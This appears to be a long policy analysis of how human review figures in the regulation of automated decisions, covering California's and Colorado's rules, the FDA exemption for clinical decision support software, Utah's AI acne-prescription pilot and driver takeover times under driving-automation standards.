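The California Privacy Protection Agency originally planned to regulate many decisions that humans make with the help of software. An early version of its rules, the *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. Under the agency's October 2024 *Draft Text of Regulations*, software substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a key factor in what a human decided.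 That definition could easily have covered the software used by the rental company's employee who carefully weighs each score.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), published that November, would have counted some uses of a spreadsheet as automated decision-making. In one example, a business uses a spreadsheet to find out what its best managers have in common, then looks for the same characteristics in junior staff to decide whom to promote. The rules would not have covered a manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' performance scores and then chose whom to promote.

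Businesses objected to this breadth. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the agency was exceeding its authority and that people should be able to opt out only of significant decisions made without human involvement. The National Law Review reports that Governor Gavin Newsom was among those who urged the agency not to stifle innovation.

In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace", which gave CalChamber much of what it wanted. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on a "higher-risk use", meaning one without human involvement, and to simplify compliance. The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions, but left open the possibility of revisiting both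 definitions. The law firm Coblentz notes that people also lost proposed opt-outs from workplace and educational profiling, surveillance in public places, and the use of their data to train the technology.

Labour and consumer groups criticised the revised text as a significant retreat, according to the National Law Review. Some businesses still thought it too broad. The California Privacy Protection Agency received 575 pages of comments from 70 commenters, made no further substantive changes, and adopted the rules in July 2025. One commenter feared that companies would avoid the rules by calling their algorithms "AI", a term the agency had deleted. The agency disagreed because the rules cover any technology that replaces human decisions, whatever a company calls it.

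The critics have a better argument about human involvement, because the final definition does not depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the rental company's employee analyses every file but nearly always agrees with the score, applicants have no right under these rules to a notice, an opt-out or an appeal. The earlier drafts would have covered them if the score was a key factor.

The agency also deleted an example from the risk assessment rules that suggested evaluating whether a system needs human involvement. It reasoned that the rules now cover only systems without human involvement. But a business that plans to make decisions without humans has particular reason to consider whether it needs them.

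The agency dropped a proposed exception that would have let businesses refuse opt-outs for reasons of security, fraud prevention or safety. A company whose fraud software turns customers away can still avoid offering an opt-out, which fraudsters would use, but it would normally have to let customers appeal to a human instead. This seems better than the original proposal because customers whom the software wrongly suspects have a way to clear themselves.

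### When an opt-out reduces risk

At most, an opt-out replaces the software's errors with those of the alternative process for the people who use it. Suppose the rental company's software wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 suitable applicants, and 5% of the applicants opt out. If these 500 people are typical, the software would have wrongly refused 10 of them, so even a perfect alternative would leave 190 wrongful refusals. If the alternative also wrongly refused 2% of the suitable applicants who opted out, the total would still be 200.

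How many errors an opt-out prevents depends on who uses it. Recent immigrants, for example, may have short credit histories that the software misreads. If the 500 who opted out were mostly people like this, and the software would have wrongly refused 50 of them, an alternative process that made no mistakes would remove a quarter of all the errors. But people have to opt out before they see the result.

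Appeals are better targeted in this respect, because people already know that the company has refused them. If 60 of the 200 wrongly refused applicants appealed and the reviewer corrected half of the decisions, appeals would reverse 30 errors, three times as many as the opt-out could prevent among typical applicants. However, appeals do nothing about errors in people's favour, since someone who gets a loan they cannot repay is unlikely to appeal.

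No figures exist yet on how many people use California's opt-out, because businesses do not have to offer it until January. Companies that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year will have to publish how many opt-out requests they received, granted and denied, with the 2027 counts due by 1 July 2028. These counts will not show what share of people opted out, because companies do not have to publish how many people were subject to automated decisions. Companies also do not have to report appeals, so one that offers appeals instead of opt-outs could report zero opt-outs without disclosing whether its reviewers ever overturn a decision.

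Few people will opt out if it costs them much. The rules forbid retaliation against those who do, but a business may charge them more or offer them less if the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data. In one of the agency's examples, a music service lets only subscribers who pay $5 a month opt out of the sale of their data, which is discriminatory unless the data are worth about that much to the service. The examples all concern selling or deleting data. A tenant's data are harder to value when a landlord uses them only to make a decision.

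Delay can discourage people from opting out as much as a higher price can. If the software takes a minute and the manual process takes three weeks, an applicant who needs somewhere to live by Friday cannot realistically opt out. The notice must describe the alternative process, but the rules do not require that process to be as fast or as accurate. A company that deliberately slowed it down would risk breaking the ban on retaliation, but one that had too few staff might not. The delay would at least be relevant under the EU's dependence criterion, which concerns whether people can reasonably opt out.

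An opt-out also does little for anyone else the system might harm. If a hospital uses software to hire nurses, an applicant may be able to opt out, but patients cannot avoid a nurse the software should have rejected. The problem is greater with physical systems such as driverless taxis. A passenger who distrusts them can take a different taxi, while a pedestrian can avoid them only by staying off the streets they use. Passengers who opt out protect pedestrians only if there are enough of them that the operator runs fewer cars. A classification scheme should therefore treat an opt-out as reducing risk only for people who can use it, and a passenger's ability to refuse a driverless taxi should not lower its rating for danger to pedestrians.

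### Colorado's alternative

Colorado takes the opposite approach to human involvement. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with one that applies from 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law drops the category of "high-risk" AI systems and the duties to manage their risks and assess their impact. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, for example by scoring or ranking people, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor. Human review does not exempt a system, so the law would cover the rental company even if its employee considered every file carefully.

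Colorado's law gives people most of their rights after the decision. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) lists a notice beforehand, an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable outcome, correction of wrong data, and review by a trained person who can override the system, but no opt-out. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) notes that businesses have to provide the human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's law covers more systems than California's rules but gives the people affected weaker rights. It also covers insurance and essential government services, which California's rules leave out.

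Colorado's attorney general has also proposed a rule to address reviewers who merely follow the software. If a decision-maker sees a person's score and the outcome matches it, the rules would presume that the score materially influenced the decision, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The business could rebut this with evidence of independent judgment. A match between score and outcome proves little in a single case, but the presumption would give businesses a reason to record how their reviewers reach decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption and at least 12 months to comply once the rules are final.

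Businesses may get extra time in practice because the AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and an April 2026 order bars the office from acting on violations that occur before the court rules on a request to block enforcement, or in the 14 days after that ruling.

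## Medical decision support: how a clinician's review lowers the class

A California business avoids the state's rules on automated decisions if a qualified person reviews the software's output. US medical device law has a similar exemption for software that advises clinicians, but it depends on how the software works, not on what the reviewer does. The software is not legally a medical device if it shows clinicians enough about each recommendation for them to check it themselves and meets three other criteria. Its developer can then sell it without clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

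### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
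3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Under the first two criteria, human review is not always enough to exempt a program. A program that works from a radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that analyses the scan itself cannot, even if a radiologist checks every result. The third criterion rules out an exemption for software that advises patients or their carers.

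The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to do, so how carefully a doctor reviews the recommendations does not change whether the software is exempt or a device. Opaque software is not exempt, even when a careful doctor uses it.

Software that recommends drugs for a particular cancer patient can fall outside device regulation because the oncologist can check its reasoning. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, a recommendation about a particular case is not exempt just because it is easy to check.

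Developers judge for themselves whether their software is exempt, although they can ask the FDA. The US health secretary can end the exemption for a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the clinician must be able to see

The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also point out anything that might weaken its recommendation, such as a missing test result.

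In one of the agency's examples, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient. It meets the fourth criterion because the oncologist can open the full study reports, see which studies best match the patient, and read the drugs' warnings. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device even if it is just as accurate as the first.

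A large set of training data does not make up for a poor explanation. In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

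A large language model could also qualify if it enables this kind of review, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March. But these models can write a convincing rationale for a wrong recommendation, so a link to the relevant guideline would help a doctor more than the model's explanation of its reasoning.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

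The previous version of the guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), was stricter because of concerns about automation bias. The FDA reasoned that a doctor who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than one who sees a list of options, and that a doctor who has to act urgently has no time to consider other information. Software therefore failed the third criterion if it gave a single recommendation, such as a risk score for a specific disease, or if it supported an urgent decision. Software for urgent decisions also failed the fourth criterion.

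Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

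| Type of software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several options, not urgent | Exempt if it meets the other criteria | Unchanged |
| Gives one recommendation or risk score, not urgent | Device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria |
| Supports an urgent decision | Device (fails criteria 3 and 4) | Device (fails criterion 4) |

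The revision therefore changed much more for single recommendations than for urgent decisions. A program that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking history and blood pressure can now avoid regulation in practice, while one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours cannot. At the briefing in March, however, FDA staff said that some 24-hour predictions might still avoid regulation, and that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device. The deciding factor is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

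The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and its examples do little to clarify it. One program assigns patients with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spinal surgeon. Both are reasonable options for such patients in general, so the FDA presumably means that only one is right for the particular patient. But the doctor is supposed to judge which one that is, and when the software chooses wrongly, the doctor does not see the better option on the screen.

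There is still a good argument for the change. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer could turn a single recommendation into a list by adding two inferior drugs below the best one. This would have satisfied the third criterion without improving the doctor's review.

However, the FDA has not explained why its earlier concern was wrong. The 2026 version still warns that urgency increases automation bias, but omits the warning about single recommendations. The agency also made these changes without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for revisions of this size. Only a year earlier, it had defended some of the positions it has since relaxed, as the National Law Review points out.

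### Time and means to review

The case for treating independent review as a safeguard is stronger in medicine than in many other fields. A doctor has to make the treatment decision anyway, whereas a company elsewhere may hire a reviewer only to satisfy a rule. The doctor has relevant training and may have information that the software lacks, for example that the patient stopped taking a previous drug because it made them dizzy. The exemption also gives developers a commercial reason to explain their recommendations, and it leaves the FDA more time for software that nobody can check.

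The main objection is that clinicians who can review a recommendation may not do so. The blog DocNotes (2026) calls the principle sound but predicts that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias will affect how clinicians use them. If a program bases a drug recommendation on five studies and a doctor needs four minutes to read each summary, reading them all takes 20 minutes, longer than many appointments. The doctor will probably read one summary or none, but the software will still be exempt.

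The FDA accounts for clinicians' limited time mainly by excluding urgent decisions from the exemption. In its examples of exempt software, it assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. This may be true of a specialist planning chemotherapy, but it is less likely to be true of a family doctor with 30 patients to see that day.

Doctors may also be unable to spot a mistake. A doctor can learn from a description of the training data that it included few patients like theirs, but not whether a particular recommendation is wrong. The doctor needs to know the condition well to judge that, and doctors probably want advice most about conditions they do not know well.

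Developers could use planted errors, as the EDPS suggests, to test whether the explanation helps. If clinicians rejected 60% of the wrong recommendations with the explanation and 58% without it, the explanation would barely help. The guidance says developers may need to test usability, but the FDA makes no specific recommendations about what the testing should involve. This is a significant gap because experiments have found that clinicians often follow wrong advice.

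### The international matrix

Software either qualifies for the exemption or does not, whereas the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the FDA, sorts medical software into four categories. In its 2014 framework, *Software as a Medical Device*, the category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

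| Condition | Informs the decision | Drives the decision | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software informs a decision if it offers options or background information. It drives a decision if it guides what happens next, for example by identifying which patients need further tests. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on its output immediately or soon.

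Three products illustrate how the matrix works:

- A program lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for a doctor to consider. It only informs the decision, so it is in category I whether high cholesterol counts as serious or non-serious.
- IDx-DR, which the FDA first authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and no eye specialist has to interpret them. Screening counts as diagnosis, and the condition is serious because it can cause permanent loss of sight, so the tool belongs in category III.
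- A program analyses brain scans to determine whether a stroke was caused by a clot or by bleeding. The condition is critical, because drugs that dissolve clots can kill a patient who is bleeding, so the program is in category IV.

The stroke program is in a higher category than the retinal tool, even though a neurologist may check every result from the stroke program and the retinal tool makes its diagnosis alone. The matrix's columns measure how directly the output leads to action, not how autonomous the software is, and a program can diagnose with or without a doctor's approval. The type of user can also matter, because the matrix classes a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support.

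Ranking the stroke program higher is reasonable, because a neurologist with minutes to act may not be able to correct its errors. The matrix is less helpful for comparing two versions of the same product. If a specialist reviewed every result from a retinal tool, the tool would probably stay in category III, even if the specialist caught most of its errors.

In a 2019 draft of the guidance, the FDA planned to use the matrix to help decide which decision-support software to regulate. FDA staff said in a 2022 webinar that the agency did not use it to interpret the criteria in the final version. The current guidance only refers readers to the matrix for more information on risk.

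### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a system that starts under full human review, which is then gradually withdrawn. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults in the state. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history. The app then scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app may not treat severe acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the other exclusions.

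Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the app prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Other accounts of the last stage differ. HealthDay reports a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

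The human is in the loop only for the first of the three stages. A physician who finds a mistake in the second stage can only reverse it, and the patient may already have used the cream for several days. This matters little for most acne creams, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. On the IMDRF matrix, mild acne is probably a non-serious condition, so even an app that treats it with no human involvement would be in category II, below the retinal tool.

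The app would not qualify for the US exemption for decision support. It analyses images and gives its output to patients, and after the first 100 patients nobody reviews its recommendations before they take effect. Utah has only agreed not to enforce some of its own laws, under a state programme for testing AI services described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in that pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

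Every acne prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. By the third stage, most of these clinicians will not have seen the prescriptions issued in their names, which makes them nominal reviewers at best. The reviews that do take place have better safeguards, because Utah's medical licensing board chose the physician who oversees them. The board had protested that nobody consulted it about Doctronic.

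### What the reviews could detect

The first 500 reviews also test whether the app is safe enough to act alone. If it makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* reviewed patients include at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the reviewers find no errors, the same formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Patients reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if no errors appear | Chance of seeing an error if the rate is 1% | Chance of seeing an error if the rate is 0.1% |
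|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% |

An app that made no mistakes on its first 100 patients could therefore still have an error rate of nearly 3%, or 30 wrong prescriptions per 1,000 patients. After 500 patients without a mistake, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which is probably low enough if the mistakes only cause dry skin. But if one patient in 2,000 had a dangerous reaction that the app should have foreseen, the first 500 patients would have only a 22% chance of including such a case.

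The sample size in the third stage depends on how many people use the app. If the app issued 200 prescriptions in a month and a physician checked 10%, the sample would be 20, which could easily contain no errors even if several percent of all prescriptions were wrong. Combining samples from several months would help, provided the company had not changed the software in the meantime.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they caught only half, 500 reviews that found no errors would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.2%. Some errors may also be impossible for them to detect. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, a physician who sees only the same photographs and answers as the app cannot know this.

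Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company also tested the app on more than 10,000 cases before the launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). If reviewers had found no errors in 10,000 cases, the highest plausible error rate would be 0.03%. That would be much stronger evidence than the pilot can provide, but only if reviewers checked every case and the cases resembled the patients who now use the app.

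Deciding what counts as an error is also a problem. Nolla must tell the state how often physicians agree with the app, but physicians also disagree with one another. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah.

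This is reassuring, but it makes real mistakes harder to find. Doctronic's first stage covers 250 patients, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) counts the physician review of these patients as a meaningful safeguard. If doctors normally disagree in about 9% of cases, 250 reviews would produce about 22 disagreements even without any real errors. An error rate of 1% would add two or three, which is well within chance variation. Someone would have to examine each disagreement to find out who was right. The state's slides mention such an analysis, which found that most of the disagreements carried only mild risks.

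Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) also objects that human review in such pilots becomes episodic instead of continuous. Spot checks measure errors but prevent very few of them. If the acne app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would on average include one of the ten errors. Patients affected by the other nine would depend on the app's weekly check-ins or on noticing the problem themselves.

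Moving to the next stage after a fixed number of patients is also a weak rule, because 100 patients with five errors count the same as 100 with none. HealthDay reports that two other companies whose health pilots Utah approved at the same time need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This requirement at least lets the state look at the errors first.

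## Driving automation: levels, controllability and the time to take over

A driver may have only seconds to correct a car that steers towards a barrier, whereas a doctor has days to correct a prescription for the wrong acne cream. Neither undoing an action afterwards nor offering an opt-out protects people in nearby cars, so unless the car can handle the problem automatically, safety depends on a person correcting it in time. Car engineers have a standard method for deciding how much the chance of such a correction should lower a fault's risk rating.

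### What the SAE levels describe

SAE International, an engineering association that sets vehicle standards, publishes the usual scale of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. The level depends on the roles of the driver and the system, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over if the system fails or reaches its limits? |
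|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1, and so is a system that keeps the car centered in its lane. A system that does both at once, for example in a traffic jam, is Level 2, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

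The levels describe how work is divided between the driver and the system and do not rank danger. A Level 4 shuttle driving around a campus at 15 km/h can do far less harm than a Level 2 car on a motorway. The level also does not measure how often the system makes mistakes or how often the driver catches them. J3016 defines the levels by the roles the designers expect the driver and the system to play, so a Level 2 car is still at Level 2 when its driver is asleep. Under the EDPS's approach to heavy reliance, that car would probably count as fully automated.

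Levels 2 and 3 depend most on a person taking over after having little to do, which people are bad at. At Levels 0 and 1 the driver is busy driving, which helps keep their attention on the road, and at Levels 4 and 5 the car should be safe even if nobody responds. A Level 2 driver must notice the system's mistakes and take over at once, even without a warning. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must respond to a request to take over. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user" (Simmons & Simmons, *Level of Driving Automation*).

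In both cases the human is on the loop, since the car keeps driving unless the person intervenes. The cases differ in who has to detect the problem. Level 3 relieves the driver of that job, but it works only if the system detects when it cannot handle a situation.

### How controllability lowers a safety rating

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, gives drivers explicit credit for live correction. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, reproduce its method. Engineers imagine a fault in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

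- Severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, from E0 to E4: how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability, from C0 to C3: whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. These people include passengers and anyone near the car, so a pedestrian who can jump clear counts too.

Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Higher levels require stricter design and testing of the system. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Engineers repeat the rating for many situations and keep the strictest result.

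Suppose a steering fault could kill someone (S3) in a situation that cars are in very often (E4). The level then depends entirely on controllability:

| Controllability | Integrity level |
|---|---|
| C3: difficult or impossible to control | D |
| C2: normally controllable | C |
| C1: simply controllable | B |

The rest of the standard's table follows the same pattern, with the three digits adding up to 10 for D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. One step of controllability counts as much as one step of severity. A potentially fatal fault that drivers can simply control (3 + 4 + 1) gets the same B as an uncontrollable one that causes at most moderate injuries (1 + 4 + 3). The standard gives far more credit for controllability than Canada's assessment gave for the power to override.

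Under the standard's guidance, a fault is C2 if at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Any fault below that threshold must be C3, whether 85% of drivers can handle it or none can.

Showing that a fault deserves its rating is harder. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) calls controllability the critical factor in the method, but says it is unclear how engineers should gather evidence for it. A small test with drivers proves little, and the drivers would know they were being tested. By the formula used for the acne app, a manufacturer would need 29 test drivers who all avoided the harm to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can avoid it.

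The method covers only malfunctioning electronics, a narrower scope than its name suggests. NHTSA's report on lane centring leaves out cases where the electronics work as designed but the system misreads the road, for example because of poor lighting. These cases need a separate analysis, although they are the mistakes people tend to associate with AI.

### Engaged, distracted and absent drivers

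Brewer and colleagues applied the method to a system that keeps a car in its lane. They rated Level 2 twice, once for a design that keeps the driver engaged and once for a driver who has stopped paying attention, which they considered foreseeable misuse.

| Fault | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers too little, so the car leaves its lane | B | D | D |
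| Switches off unexpectedly | B | D | D |
| Steers too much, so the car leaves its lane | D | D | D |

In the same car, the first two faults are rated B or D depending on whether the driver is paying attention. The rating for the third stays the same either way, presumably because a sudden swerve can take the car out of its lane before anyone reacts.

There are good reasons to doubt the more favourable assumption. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator experiments in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual after less than an hour of automated driving. At 130 km/h, a car covers another 29 to 54 metres in that time. Checking that the driver is still there may not help. Many trains have a device that stops the train unless the operator regularly presses a button, and some operators have learned to press it while half asleep. Brewer and colleagues warn that drivers could similarly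 learn to keep a hand on the steering wheel while half asleep if that is all the car checks for.

The rating affects what the manufacturer has to build. If the driver is engaged, the system can switch itself off when a fault occurs. If not, it has to keep steering until the driver is ready or bring the car to a stop, which may require backup components. Assuming an attentive driver can therefore save a manufacturer money, much as naming a reviewer can let a company avoid regulation.

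Switching off can also be a bad response to inattention. NHTSA describes a lane-centring system that, its manual warns, may alert the driver and switch off within five seconds if it detects no driver engagement. A driver who has dropped a phone will probably look up, but if the driver has fainted, nobody will be steering the moving car. Some designs bring the car to a stop instead, which seems clearly better.

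When no driver is present, there may be nobody in the car to correct a fault. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability at Levels 4 and 5, and noted that some of these vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. They assumed C3, the worst controllability class. Losing the driver therefore raises the required integrity level, and the manufacturer has to compensate with a more reliable system. As a result, a Level 4 car built to meet ASIL D may well be safer than a Level 2 car built to meet ASIL B on the assumption that its driver is watching.

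### The ten-second rule

For Level 3, the main question is how long the driver gets to respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets this time for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty database lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

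The handover works as follows:

1. The system issues a "transition demand". It must do this as soon as it detects an unexpected problem, such as bad weather, and well in advance of a known one, such as the end of the motorway. Any film on the car's built-in screen stops.
2. The car keeps driving itself, and the warning becomes more insistent after four seconds at most.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts to bring itself to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing this, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start immediately.

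The driver can override the system at any time. When the car stops itself, it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², which gives these distances if it has not already slowed down:

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m |
| First 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |

A car at the higher speed can therefore travel more than half a kilometre between the demand and a standstill. During the ten seconds, the system has to keep driving safely and must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. If the driver does not respond, the system is meant to bring the car to a stop. A car stopped in a motorway lane is still dangerous, but much less so than a moving car with nobody in control.

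The system also has to check that the driver is available. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also find at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warnings it must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car starts to stop, even if it does so as soon as the rules allow.

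### How long drivers take

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the average driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from the event that required a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 average times for different groups and conditions had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

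The range partly reflects how much time people had. In the slowest case, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. More than half of the 520 averages came from urgent situations, where a collision was at most eight seconds away or the researchers had told people to react as fast as possible. The mean was 2.25 seconds in those situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The slower mean is the better comparison for a transition demand under Regulation 157, since the car is supposed to keep driving safely in the meantime.

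Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. In experiments, people were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so the averages may underestimate the time needed by a driver who has not had to take over in six months.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between the averages, not between individual drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Safety therefore depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver.

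*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds between drivers. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these drivers' times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for such data, about 8% of the drivers would take longer than seven seconds and about 1% longer than ten. In 1,000 takeovers, roughly a dozen cars would begin to stop before their drivers had responded.

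Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used simulators, and only five used real cars. Liang and colleagues report 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. Takeover times averaged 1.14 seconds overall, with averages by manufacturer ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were faster than those in the simulators, but they were probably test drivers whose job was to watch for problems. Neither source is good evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner would respond while watching a film.

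A quick response may also be a poor one, since the measured time ends at the driver's first action, which could be braking hard without checking the mirror. Brewer and colleagues mention studies suggesting that drivers need around ten seconds to refocus their attention on the road. If that is right, the minimum in Regulation 157 leaves no margin. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that are a little more reassuring. One, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, and another that anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

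Lengthening the interval alone would not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues found that drivers do better with some time to spare, but too much can make things worse because people may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This is sensible in principle, but the responses of the drivers who most need extra time may be the hardest to predict.

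Allowing time for a takeover does not help if the system fails to detect that it has a problem. The driver then has to detect the fault, as at Level 2, even though Level 3 allows the driver not to watch the road. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, lists such "silent failures" among the factors that significantly affect takeover time.

### Who is responsible under the UK Act

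UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who is responsible in Great Britain for what a car does if its driver takes over too late or not at all. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a car must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 system cannot pass, however attentive its driver is. A car that needs a human check therefore cannot enter the class in which a company takes responsibility for the driving, whereas the US medical exemption regulates software more lightly when a clinician can check it.

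Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction. What the person inside is responsible for depends on the situation:

| Situation | Responsibility for how the car drives |
|---|---|
| The car only assists the driver | The driver |
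| The car drives itself with a "user-in-charge" in position to take control | The company; the user has immunity from driving offences |
| The user-in-charge has not taken over by the end of the transition period | The user, unless the car fails to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The car drives itself with no user-in-charge | The company, with a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems |

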